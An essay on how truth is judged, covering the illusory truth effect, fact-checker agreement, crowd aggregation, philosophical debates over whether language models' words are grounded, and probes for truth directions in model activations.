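Asking people to judge the truth of a statement when they first see it weakens the effect. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations in studies that did this, compared with 0.42 in studies where people first did an unrelated task instead. It was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41).

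### The speaker's intention

*The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a speaker's intention affects judgements of truth. In the study, 509 Americans read 24 short stories that included the correct figure. In one, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports either 499 or 500. The story says that he was trying either to inform the public accurately or to inflate the politician's popularity. Participants then judged whether his report was true or false.

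The odds of calling a report true were about 13 times as high when the speaker meant to inform as when he meant to deceive. A participant with a 50% chance of accepting the deceiver's figure would have about a 93% chance of accepting the same figure from the honest speaker. Participants were also more likely to accept the round number, 500, than 499, although 499 is closer to 463.

The preference for round numbers needn't be a mistake, since a listener can reasonably take "500" to mean "about 500", which is a different claim from "499". Handley-Miner and colleagues are also cautious about this result because three of their preliminary studies did not find it. The effect of deceptive intent is harder to explain as a difference in meaning, because the same words describe the same rally. The researchers suggest that people call a report false partly to warn others about its source. If so, some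 partisans who reject accurate news from the other side's outlets may know that the figures are right. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings could also be teaching it to use "true" and "false" in this way.

In a separate study of 672 Democrats and Republicans, the claims followed logically from real scientific findings but had a political slant. For example, researchers attributed between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths to unsafe abortion, and the news report gave the figure as "up to 13.2%". The more strongly participants thought that an outlet meant to mislead, the more often they called its report false (*r* = −0.56). This is only a correlation, and participants might have inferred an intent to mislead because they had already decided that the report was false.

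Handley-Miner and colleagues chose claims that were neither perfectly accurate nor wildly wrong, and they don't expect intention to matter much outside that range. If the journalist had reported 463 or 50,000, people would probably have agreed about whether he was right.

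## How can a verdict be trusted when every judge can err?

In the experiments on news headlines, researchers usually counted an answer as correct if it matched a fact-checker's verdict. But fact-checkers can be wrong, and so can any experts used to test them, and anyone who tests those experts.

### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since antiquity, when they called it the *diallelus*, or wheel. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) explains it with an image from Descartes. You can throw the bad apples out of a pile because you already know how good and bad apples look, feel and taste. To throw out your false beliefs, you need a good method for spotting them. To find out whether a method is good, you have to check whether it keeps the true beliefs and removes the false ones. But if you could already tell which were which, you wouldn't need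 the method.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reduces the puzzle to two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? It seems we can't answer either without first answering the other. A theory of what truth is, such as the correspondence theory, doesn't settle either question.

Chisholm describes three responses. *Sceptics* conclude that nobody can answer either question. *Methodists* start with a test and accept whatever passes it. John Locke, for example, held that a belief is credible only if it comes from sense experience in the right way. *Particularists* start with things they are sure of, such as "this is a hand", and work out tests from those.

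Chisholm favours particularism. He objects that methodists begin with a sweeping rule and cannot say why they chose it. David Hume applied Locke's rule so strictly that he could no longer claim to know that trees or houses exist, which Chisholm compares to throwing out the good apples with the bad. A particularist can notice that most of what she sees and remembers turns out to be true, and adopt the modest rule of trusting her senses unless something about the occasion gives her a reason not to.

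This doesn't refute the sceptic, and Chisholm admits that particularists assume what the sceptic denies. But sceptics also assume something, which is that neither question can be answered independently of the other. Not everyone accepts his three-way division. Thomas Kelly found a spectrum of positions, while Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that there are only two solutions, a sceptical one and one he would have called "particularism" if Chisholm hadn't already used the name.

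Other philosophers have tried to explain how we could be justified in trusting a procedure without first proving that it works. Ernest Sosa's answer is a form of reliabilism. A child whose eyesight is reliable can know that there is a dog in the room without knowing anything about eyesight. Later she can use what she has seen to study how eyes work and understand why she was right to trust them. Nicholas Rescher's answer is pragmatist. He starts with the goal of believing what is true and checks whether a method's results serve it. If they do, he still has to show that this success is connected with truth, and he thinks he can do so only when "all the pieces fit together".

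Both replies look circular. Sosa relies on eyesight to argue that eyesight is reliable, and Robert Amico objects that Rescher assumes from the start that coherence is a sign of truth. Chisholm had anticipated this kind of reply. He asks how we could know that the methods of science produce good beliefs unless we could already tell good beliefs from bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether using a method to support itself is always a mistake.

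The circle is less of a problem for comparing two judges than for defeating scepticism. People can score a weather forecaster by looking out of the window. Their eyesight is fallible, but it doesn't fail on the days when the forecaster's model fails, so the comparison still shows how good the forecaster is. A record of such scores can justify trust in a fallible judge, provided the source of the scores doesn't make the same mistakes.

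### How often fact-checkers agree

It is harder to score fact-checkers, because nobody publishes an answer key for political claims. Researchers have mostly compared fact-checkers with one another instead.

For *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) collected articles that the American organisations Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find claims that both had checked. Of 11,639 claims that Snopes had checked, 749 had a match at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave 521 of these (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed.

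| Reason for the different ratings | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Scam" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own salaries by 21%, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown |
| Not quite the same claim | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died during the Capitol riot, PolitiFact whether only one did |
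| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX's vaccination "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| Contradictory verdicts | 1 | The two read "anyone" differently in a column by the politician Ben Carson about deporting people for voter fraud |

Lee and colleagues conclude that there was only one real conflict in 749 claims. This overstates the agreement, because they sorted the differences after seeing the verdicts and read only the cases where the ratings differed. If the software wrongly matched 57 of those, it probably also wrongly matched some of the 521 agreements. A reader who wants to know whether a claim is "False" or "Mostly False" may also see a difference in focus as a real disagreement. But in most of these cases the two organisations had found the same facts and summed them up differently.

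Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found less agreement between fact-checkers in 2018, using statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Lee and colleagues report in an appendix that she collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, and that two raters found 77 claims that both outlets had checked. The outlets gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of these claims, or about 64%, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site.

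Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, removes it with the formula

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if each judge handed out their usual mix of ratings at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lim's was 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 31% of the claims. The fact-checkers agreed more about obvious truths and falsehoods, and less about statements in the middle of the scale.

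Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same pattern in statements Donald Trump made as president. Of 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, about 77% also appeared in the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading statements. Where both organisations had graded how bad a statement was, their grades were only moderately correlated (*r* = 0.45). Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got the *Post*'s harshest ordinary rating, four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

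Markowitz and colleagues also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false, but their data could hardly have shown disagreement, because the *Post*'s database contained no statements that the newspaper had judged true. As a partial test, they searched it for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found one. The other 63 may be missing because the *Post* agreed with PolitiFact or because it never checked them. A small comparison with two other organisations is more informative. Of 100 PolitiFact statements chosen at random, Snopes had checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of these was true.

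These studies suggest that fact-checkers seldom contradict each other outright about a specific claim, but often differ over how misleading it is. When Lim's preliminary results appeared, the journalism institute Poynter (2017) similarly described assigning a rating as "an editorial, not a scientific, method". Someone who uses fact-checks as reference labels would do better to keep the specific finding, such as "salaries have not changed since 2009", than the rating.

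### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement is useful only if it is related to truth. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) argues that fact-checkers treat facts as simpler than they are. It objects, for example, to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts. If a politician says that crime rose because the government cut the police, the rise and the cut may both have happened but be unconnected, and a single rating cannot express that. The paper also objects to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. Uscinski and Butler think these habits hide real political disagreements about what the facts are.

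*Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (Amazeen, 2015) replied that critics of fact-checking had generalised too far from anecdotes and had not measured how common the bad practices were. It also presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (Uscinski, 2015) answered that consistency doesn't establish accuracy, since fact-checkers could agree because they share the same political biases rather than because they all have access to the truth.

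Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot decide between these explanations. Fact-checkers also read one another's work, so their verdicts aren't independent even if the fact-checkers have no political bias. PolitiFact's article on DMX's vaccination, for example, cited the one from Snopes. The comparison of Trump with Joe Biden by Markowitz and colleagues doesn't help much either, because they had only 11 PolitiFact statements from Biden's first hundred days and looked mainly at whether the *Post* had chosen to check them.

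But the two explanations aren't equally likely for every claim. If fact-checkers had falsely reported that Congress left its salaries alone, anyone could have disproved it with a payslip. Shared bias is a better explanation for agreement about claims that lack such evidence, such as why the economy grew or what the national debt will do. According to Lee and colleagues, Marietta and colleagues (2015) found that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt. Uscinski and Butler's criticism is therefore strongest for predictions and claims about causes, while Amazeen's reply works best for specific claims like the one about salaries, where their case is weakest.

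### Crowds and majorities

Professional fact-checking is slow, so social media companies have turned to their users. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* explains that Meta, which owns Facebook, has scaled back its partnerships with fact-checkers in favour of community notes, which users write and rate. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) collect 21 studies of such efforts in the findings appendix to *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*. They conclude that neither professionals nor users do well on all three of trust, scalability and impact. None of the three is a measure of accuracy, though, and the public can trust a wrong verdict.

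In 2021 Jennifer Allen and three colleagues published a more direct comparison in *Science Advances*. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, and laypeople rated the same articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average rating from a small, politically balanced crowd matched the professionals' ratings about as closely as those ratings matched one another. The Washington Stand reports that all three professionals gave the same rating to only 49.3% of the articles, with a kappa of 0.38. The study shows that crowds can replace fact-checkers for some purposes, but because it used the fact-checkers' ratings as its standard, it cannot show whether either group was right.

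A crowd can do better than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose five people each judge a claim and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. The probability of this is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or 5.8%. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four people are wrong. With fifteen people, the majority is wrong on only 0.4% of claims.

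Now suppose the claim is that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July. This is false, since the Earth is closest in early January, but many people in the northern hemisphere believe something like it because they think distance explains the seasons. If the misconception makes each person wrong 80% of the time, the majority verdict of five people is wrong 94.2% of the time, and adding more people raises that figure.

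Most real collections of claims contain both kinds. The last row of the table assumes that one claim in ten involves a shared misconception.

| Claims | One judge wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Shared misconception | 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Nine ordinary for every misconception | 26% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

In the mixed case, the error rate never falls below 10%, however large the crowd is. Adding people removes the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share.

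The choice of people therefore matters as much as their number. Democrats and Republicans often err in opposite directions on political claims, so there is good reason to balance a crowd by party. But balance doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make. For example, repetition makes false statements seem truer to people of either party, so a rumour that everyone has heard repeatedly may fool the whole crowd.

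### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority also gives a careless judge as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each judge is when nobody knows the correct answers. It works because accurate judges tend to agree with one another, while a careless judge agrees with the others less often.

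The simplest version involves three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who each call the same claims true or false. Half of the claims are true, each person is as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one, and their mistakes are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If p(i) and p(j) are their accuracies, the share of claims on which they agree is

a(ij) = p(i)p(j) + (1 − p(i))(1 − p(j)),

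which rearranges to

2a(ij) − 1 = (2p(i) − 1)(2p(j) − 1).

The term 2p − 1 measures how much better a person does than guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the claims, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. We can work out each judge's accuracy from these figures without looking up any answers. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two numbers that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This is the square of 2p − 1, where p is Ana's accuracy, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo.

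These accuracies also show how much to trust each verdict. If all three call a claim true, the probability that it is true is about 99%. If Ana and Ben say "true" and Cleo says "false", the probability is 94%. If Ben and Cleo say "true" and Ana says "false", it is 51%, so the majority is barely more likely to be right than Ana.

Dawid and Skene's full method drops the assumptions that half of the claims are true and that judges make both kinds of mistake equally often. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. From these estimates, it calculates better probabilities for the answers, giving more weight to the better judges. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. The method still requires the judges' mistakes to be independent among claims with the same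 correct answer. It also needs many claims for its estimates to be reliable. If Ben and Cleo happened to agree on 60% of a small sample instead of 62%, Ana's estimated accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%.

Agreement rates alone also fit two different sets of accuracies. Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because people who are usually wrong about a true-or-false question agree on the wrong answer. To choose between the two sets, somebody has to assume that the judges are usually right or check a few of their answers. Checking a few answers resembles Chisholm's particularism, which starts from particular cases of knowledge.

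Shared errors do more damage. Suppose Ben now copies Cleo, who is right 70% of the time, while Ana is still right 90% of the time. Ben and Cleo agree on every claim, and Ana agrees with each of them on 66%. The formula gives Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 100% because they always agree, even though their agreement comes from copying. It gives Ana, the best judge, the lowest accuracy, 66%.

Statisticians can sometimes catch copying by adding a fourth judge. Four judges form six pairs, which gives six agreement rates for estimating four accuracies, and the estimates will be inconsistent if two of the judges copy each other. But this doesn't detect a misconception that everyone shares. The judges described earlier are right about 80% of ordinary claims and 20% of claims that involve a misconception, so any two of them agree on 68% of claims of either kind. If true and false claims are equally common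 in both groups, their votes look exactly like those of people who are right 80% of the time about everything. The method would report an accuracy of 80%, which is in effect how often each judge gives the answer most people believe. The real figure is 74%, and no number of extra judges would reveal the mistake.

### Checks from outside

Exposing a shared error takes evidence other than more opinions. For the claim about the Earth and the Sun, a measurement is enough. Photographs taken through the same telescope in January and July show the Sun about 3% wider in January. The camera may be slightly inaccurate, but its errors don't come from beliefs about why summers are warm, as the crowd's mistake did.

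Records can do the same for past events. A payroll shows whether Congress raised its members' salaries, whatever fact-checkers think of politicians. Clerks make mistakes and officials sometimes falsify documents, so a record is most useful when it comes from people who had no stake in the dispute and did not rely on the same source as the judges. A second newspaper that copied its figures from the first adds no evidence, for the same reason that Ben added nothing to Cleo.

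Predictions can test claims that nobody can look up. Chisholm quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on a traveller of good judgement who takes a wrong road without suspecting it and is "followed by others". When the road ends in a coal pit, it takes no great judgement to see that he has gone wrong. The others' agreement about the route was no evidence that it was right, because they were following him. Uscinski and Butler reasonably objected to rating predictions before the event, but afterwards a failed prediction is good evidence against the judge who made it. A successful prediction is weaker evidence in the judge's favour if it was vague or if people who disagreed with the judge had predicted the same thing.

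Checking a random sample of claims can reveal that a panel is wrong more often than its agreement suggests. Suppose the panel of five judges a large collection in which one claim in ten involves a shared misconception. From the judges' agreement, a researcher would expect their majority to be wrong on 5.8% of claims. She picks 200 claims at random and looks up the answers. She expects about 12 mistakes but finds about 29, far too many to be explained by chance. Even if the answers she looks up were wrong 2% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the panel's mistakes, she would expect about 15 mismatches and find about 32, so she would still know that something was wrong.

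The sample has to include the kinds of claim on which people might make the same mistake. If the researcher picks only claims that are easy to look up, such as salaries and dates, she will learn only how accurate the panel is on those. The panel may be much worse at explaining what caused a recession, even though its members may agree just as often.

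## Can a system trained on text be answerable to the facts?

Water boils at about 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, where the air pressure is lower. A person can check this with a thermometer, but a language model trained only on text cannot, so it seems to have to rely on what people have written, and they may all have made the same mistake.

Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking that the answers of a model trained on text have no proper connection to the facts. One test of each reason is to ask what a model should be unable to do if the reason is a good one. Another is to ask whether the reason applies equally to Rosa, an imaginary woman who has always lived by the sea and has only read about boiling water on mountains. If it does, it is also an argument against learning from books.

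### Learning without perception

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the debate, traces one worry to the "grounding problem" that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone would look up "boil", find "bubble" and "heat", look those up and find more words, but never encounter hot water. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that models trained only on text are in this position and cannot learn what words mean.

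A model without instruments can't tell how hot a particular pan of boiling water in the Andes is today, as we would expect if the problem is a lack of perception, but Rosa can't tell either. Air pressure changes with the weather, so the water may boil most of a degree below the usual figure, and nothing written last year contains today's reading.

By contrast, Rosa believes the general claim about 3,000 metres on *testimony*, the word of other people, which is also how most of us know about history, distant countries and our own dates of birth. If testimony can give her knowledge, we can't dismiss a model's answer just because the model has never observed boiling water.

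A critic might reply that Rosa has boiled water at home, so she knows what the book describes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Izzy, who has no such experience. He has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it competently. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that his messages are about the outside world. But a sceptic could say that they are about the world only because Izzy has a human brain.

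Text can also carry information about things that its reader has never seen. Travellers and physicists measured the temperature of boiling water at many heights, and other people copied their figures into cookbooks and engineering tables. If water boiled at 95 °C at 3,000 metres, instead of about 90 °C, most of those books would contain that figure, and a model trained on them would probably output it too. The model's answer therefore depends on how water behaves, though only through a long chain of writers. Millière and Buckner think that training text arguably gives models this kind of causal link to the world.

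Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, objects that such links are hard to retrace and easy to break. He cites research that found that large collections of text contain the myth that people use only 10% of their brains much more often than the correct statement. A model that only repeated the most common claim would repeat the myth. It might also say that water boils at 100 °C in La Paz, 3,600 metres up, because the sentence "water boils at 100 °C" is so common. Rosa would make the same mistake if her schoolbook had left out altitude, but she can decide to trust one physics table over a hundred cookbooks. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do something similar, because its lack of eyes doesn't settle the question.

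### Whether the words are about water

A more radical objection is that a model's sentences aren't about water at all, and so can't be true or false. To answer it, Mandelkern and Linzen compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends them in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

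All of Luke's information about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence that actually describes Gödel. Yet when Luke says "Peano", he refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This illustrates *externalism*, the view that a word's reference can depend on its history and not only on what the speaker believes.

Hilary Putnam, one of the philosophers who developed externalism, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

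Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer in the same way. The words in its training text have a history that connects them to things in the world, even if the model has no access to that history. They don't claim to have proved this, because a model might not belong to the relevant community of speakers.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, required a speaker not only to have encountered a word but also to intend to use it for whatever others use it for. It is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch argues that developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, so the design takes the place of the intention. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's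 words get their meaning from the human text it learned from. But they point out that models can introduce names for things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn with typed characters, and no earlier text could have supplied those references.

None of these positions predicts that a model will fail at anything a user could observe. A model's advice to boil potatoes for longer at 3,000 metres works whether or not the model's word "potatoes" refers to potatoes. Reference also doesn't make an answer reliable, since Luke refers to Peano and is still wrong about him.

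### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter only wants to make an impression. Some philosophers argue that ChatGPT fits this definition whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, its design suggests that it intends to sound like a person. On this view, ChatGPT can often be right and still be a bullshitter, because a good bullshitter includes some truths to be convincing.

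The stage of training that uses people's ratings favours truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. A rater who knows some physics will mark down an answer that water boils at 100 °C at 3,000 metres, but one who doesn't may prefer a confident mistake. *The Polite Liar* (2025) says that the ratings reflect fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, but it goes too far in concluding that nothing in the training pushes a model towards truth. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences selects a model's internal states partly for helping it give accurate answers.

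Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the "redescription fallacy". Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that this is all it can do. Predicting the next line of a physics table may be easier for a system that has learned how pressure affects boiling.

Other critics think Frankfurt's word "bullshit" doesn't fit language models. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* calls its use a category error, because Frankfurt was writing about agents who can know things, which language models are not. Mácha argues that a model has no concept of truth to disregard, unlike a human bullshitter, who understands what truth is and could tell it if he wanted to.

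A mercury thermometer has no concern for truth, but its reading changes with the temperature. A model's lack of concern for truth therefore doesn't show that its answers are insensitive to the facts. To test whether they are, someone could ask it for the boiling point of fresh water at 1,500 metres, at 3,000 metres and on the shore of the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level. The correct answers are about 95, 90 and 101 °C. A system that had learned only that unusual altitudes go with figures below 100 would get the Dead Sea wrong. Rosa could take the same test, and she might pretend to know the answers.

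*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also aims to measure indifference to truth, and introduces a "Bullshit Index" to do so. It then treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. No score could establish that they are such agents, because that depends on what an agent is.

### Storing facts one at a time

Mácha argues that models give false answers because they lack proper representations of propositions, the things that can be true or false. He treats this as a separate problem from unreliable training text, because even a model trained only on true sentences could recombine their parts into a false one. For example, it might take "90 °C" from a sentence about water's boiling point at 3,000 metres and give it as the boiling point at 1,500 metres.

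Mácha defines a proposition as a separate unit that has a truth value, that someone can find and change independently, and that is linked to a checkable state of affairs or a reliable substitute, such as a curated database. He accepts that current models represent propositions in some form, but says that they spread each one over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers), which also help to represent other things. As evidence, he cites a case in which researchers corrected a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After they changed its answer to "Windhoek", it was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

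If Mácha is right, an engineer who corrects the boiling point a model gives for water may accidentally change the one it gives for alcohol. Rosa's brain probably doesn't store each fact separately either, and she may confuse similar figures. But hearing about Windhoek wouldn't make her less sure about Moscow, so the example does show a difference between a person and that model. However, the example concerns engineers altering a model's internal numbers, which a user who types the correct figure into a conversation doesn't do. To show that models can't keep facts apart when they answer questions, Mácha would also need evidence from their answers.

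The philosopher David Chalmers points out that people give many wrong answers too. Mácha replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs that they can justify, while a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. He adds that models say so many false things that nobody could interpret them as having a largely true and consistent set of beliefs. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Millière and Buckner's report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science. High scores don't prove understanding, since the test questions may have appeared in the training text, and Millière and Buckner note that small changes to a familiar puzzle can make performance collapse. But Mácha's argument requires models to be wrong on a massive scale, and occasional collapses are far from enough to show this.

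### Who decides what counts as true

Developers often call the reference labels in a training set or test the "ground truth". Some scholars of technology object that this name hides where the labels come from. Developers choose which texts to collect, which categories to use and whom to pay for judgements. OpenAI had 40 English-speaking workers judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported considerable disagreement among them. Users of the finished model see a single confident answer that doesn't show this disagreement.

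Suppose a test asks, "At what temperature does water boil?" and gives "100 °C" as the correct answer. A model that replies "It depends on the air pressure" loses a mark even though its answer is better. People also chose the Celsius scale and adopted sea level as the usual reference point. But once they have agreed on a scale, a height and how pure the water is, the boiling point doesn't depend on what labellers say, so water on top of a mountain boils below 100 °C even if they all mark "100 °C" as correct.

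The critics are right that a model will tend to share the blind spots of the people who wrote its texts and labels. A model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe, as would most people who had read only those texts. But those people could go on to make new observations, while the model would still have only the old texts.

### Feedback from outside the text

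Many models no longer have only text to draw on. Developers also give them search tools, programs and measuring instruments, and Millière and Buckner note that people call the resulting systems "agents".

Suppose a model has access to a barometer in a kitchen at 3,000 metres. The pressure there is usually about 70 kilopascals, but today it is 68. The model can write a short program that uses a standard approximation for water, the Antoine equation:

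T = 1730.63 / (8.07131 − log₁₀ P) − 233.426,

where T is the boiling point in degrees Celsius and P is the pressure in millimetres of mercury. A pressure of 68 kilopascals is about 510 millimetres, which gives a boiling point of 89.2 °C. If a thermometer in the boiling water then shows 89, the calculation has passed a test it could have failed. If it shows 95, either one of the instruments is faulty or the model has made a mistake, perhaps by assuming that the water is pure. No book could have told it this.

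Tools differ in what they can correct. A search engine mostly supplies more testimony, which may all come from one source. A program can catch an error in arithmetic, but if someone mistypes the pressure, it will calculate from the wrong number. The thermometer responds to the water itself. Its reading can be evidence for the model even though the model receives only the characters "89". Rosa also receives only those characters when she reads a digital thermometer, and they are evidence for her because the heat of the water caused them to appear.

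A model must also use its tools well. Early critics complained that chatbots sent badly phrased queries to databases and misread the results. A model may also ignore the thermometer's reading and repeat the textbook figure. People can test for these failures of skill. If a model consults the thermometer and changes its answer when the reading differs, its judgement is grounded, because the reading can correct it. Without tools, its answers are grounded only on subjects where careful writers and raters would have corrected a mistake, which include the boiling point of water but may not include a widely repeated rumour.

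### Disputes about behaviour and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements are about what models do. Researchers can test whether a model's answers change correctly with altitude, whether correcting one fact introduces errors in others, and whether the model uses a thermometer's reading instead of a familiar figure.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the results. Whether a model "knows" that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres depends partly on what knowledge requires. A reliabilist may say yes if the process that produced the answer is reliable enough. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can know things will say no, however accurate the model is. Whether the model "refers" or "bullshits" also depends partly on what those terms require. Millière and Buckner find the same mixture of verbal and factual disagreement in the debate about whether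 models reason, and report that researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes.

"Belief" is harder to classify, because most accounts of it involve both inner states and behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think there is strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, but find it less clear that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to chatbots, because everyone describes chatbots as answering questions, and answering a question presupposes both.

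Millière and Buckner report that a common reason for doubting that a language model can be answerable to the facts is that its answers can change with the wording of a question. This would matter whether or not we describe models as having beliefs. Suppose a model gives 90 °C when asked directly for the boiling point of water in a high-altitude village, but uses 100 °C in a recipe for the same village. A cook there can't rely on the model. She also can't tell from the two answers alone whether it has no settled figure or has one that it failed to use in the recipe.

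## Do language models represent truth internally?

Researchers mainly use *probes* to test whether a model that gives inconsistent answers has the right one stored internally. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict whether a sentence is true from the numbers the model computes while processing it.

### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on this model and three others of similar or smaller size.

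For their simplest test they used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and set aside 478 for testing. They gave the model each sentence and recorded its activations at the final full stop, by which point it has processed all the words. For each layer, they then trained a classifier of the form

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

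Here h is the list of activations for one sentence, μ is the average list for the training sentences, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means the classifier multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds up the results. The function σ turns this total into p, the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts the weights in 1,000 small steps so that p moves towards 1 for the true sentences and towards 0 for the false ones.

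Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 3) and trained weights of (1, −0.5). A sentence with activations (3, 2) differs from the average by (2, −1), which gives a total of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. A sentence with activations (−1, 4) gives a total of −2.5 and a probability of 8%.

Geometrically, each list of activations is a point in space, and the weights w are an arrow called the *truth direction*. The further a sentence's point lies along the arrow, the higher its score. Each layer has its own truth direction.

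Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, which is how often it gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and one that always scores the false sentence higher gets 0. Going by Pfänder and Altay's averages, people's ratings of news headlines would get about 0.79 on the same scale. From the fourth layer onwards, Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on new sentences about cities, though these sentences are much easier to judge than headlines.

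### Early work and the problem of negation

Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method pairs each statement with its opposite and searches for a direction that classifies one as true and the other as false. This consistency is a weak requirement, because reversing every verdict would leave them just as consistent, and a person with coherent but mistaken beliefs would also meet it. In the same year, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complex classifiers with labels. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) presented evidence that a single direction was enough, and that it carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

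Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements with the word "not" added. Four sentences show how a probe that is perfect on statements without "not" could be useless once the word is added.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
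| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

A probe can get the first two rows right by tracking either truth or whether the names belong together. If it tracks the names, it will get the other two rows wrong.

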